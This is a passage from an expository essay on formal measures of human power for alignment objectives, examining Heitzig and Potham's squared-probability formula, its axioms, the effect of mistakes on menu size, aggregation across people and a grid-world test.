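where the exponent ζ is greater than 1. They suggest 2. Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits. Since every V(g) lies between 0 and 1, no goal can dominate because of its reward scale.

Suppose the person never makes mistakes, so V(g) is the highest probability of g that any option on her menu offers. If ζ were 1, the sum would equal the number of goals times the expected best choice, for equally likely tastes that assign 1 to success and 0 to failure. If ζ is 2, the sum is still a sum of maxima, because the square of the highest probability is the highest of the squared probabilities, so it is still monotone and submodular. But each taste now values a lottery by the square of its probability of success, which is not expected utility, so the measure violates independence.

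The next table shows the effect with two goals, reaching a and reaching b:

| Menu | Average of V(g) | Worst case | Sum of squares | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| coin toss between a and b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| a and b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

All three measures rank the menu of a and b highest. The average ranks the toss equal to either sure outcome, the worst case ranks it higher, and the sum of squares ranks it lower.

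Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive the formula from seven axioms in a later version of the theory, presented in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Under these axioms, for example, a person's power doesn't depend on how the goals are labeled, rises whenever she becomes more able to attain any one of them, and isn't affected by goals she can't attain. Another axiom makes power additive when someone plays two unrelated games at once, which leads to the logarithm.

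The departure from averaging comes from one axiom, which they call reliability preference: shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. ζ = 1 satisfies the other six axioms. Reliability preference is open to dispute. If a person can attain each of two goals with probability 0.5, the squares of the probabilities sum to 0.5. If the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1, the sum rises to 0.82, although one of her goals is now nearly out of reach. If power means being able to pursue a wide range of goals, she has not obviously gained any.

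Heitzig and Potham are more tentative about the chances within a single goal. The 2026 version uses a discounted probability of success here, which is an ordinary average over what might happen. They say that stricter axioms about mixing would be hard to defend outside a theory of rational choice, and they call the simple form a pragmatic choice.

### Menus that are too long

The measure also allows for mistakes, and this is where it can give up monotonicity. Suppose each of k actions attains a different goal, and a person trying for one of them is e^β times as likely to pick the right action as any particular wrong one. She succeeds with probability

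e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

If β = 2, e^β is about 7.4, and with ζ = 2 the results are:

| Number of actions | Chance of picking the right one | Sum of squares | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.55 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 2.13 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 1.57 | 0.65 |

Twenty actions give her hardly more power than two. Heitzig and Potham show that the best number of actions is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is 6.4 here. A robot that maximized empowerment, as Klyubin and colleagues define it, would instead offer her as many actions as it could.

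Mistakes produce this limit only when combined with a preference for reliability. With mistakes alone (ζ = 1), the sum would be k · e^β/(e^β + k − 1), which rises toward 7.4 as k grows because the new goals more than make up for the extra errors. In Le Lec and Tarroux's experiments, subjects valued a menu less than its best item. This gives some reason to want a measure that can fall as options are added, but it does not support this particular formula.

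In the 2025 design, a person's power also depends on the robot's own options, because people choose their actions as if the robot would do the worst thing it has not ruled out. Suppose a person has two goals and faces two unlabeled buttons, each of which makes the robot bring about one of them. She can only guess, so she can reach either goal with a probability of 0.5, and her power is −1 bit. If the robot labels the buttons and commits itself to the labels, it gives up options and her power rises to 1 bit. The design therefore takes some account of how people react to what others might do, whereas POWER leaves this to whoever specifies the decision process.

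To combine the power of different people, the robot in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version tries to keep down the sum over people of 1/X, where X = 2^W is a person's effective number of goals. If two people can each attain two goals, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them is left with a single goal, her term alone is 1, so the total exceeds 1 however much the other person gains. No increase in his power can therefore compensate for taking away her last choice, whereas a large enough increase could if the robot averaged power across people.

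Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 design in a small grid world where a locked door separated a person from part of the map. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without any information about where the person wanted to go. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and choosing which goals to include was easy because every open cell was a possible goal.

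In richer settings, choosing the possible goals again raises the question of which preferences are relevant. Heitzig and Potham note that if goals were single states, the set of goals would cause problems when someone described the world in finer detail, as in the lamp example. They also warn that a poor choice of possible goals could lead to wishful thinking about how much power people have. The 2026 version suggests that a robot could learn which goals people have, and replace the unweighted sum over goals with an expected value that gives more likely goals more weight. The robot would then need probabilities for people's goals, as Arrow's measure does.
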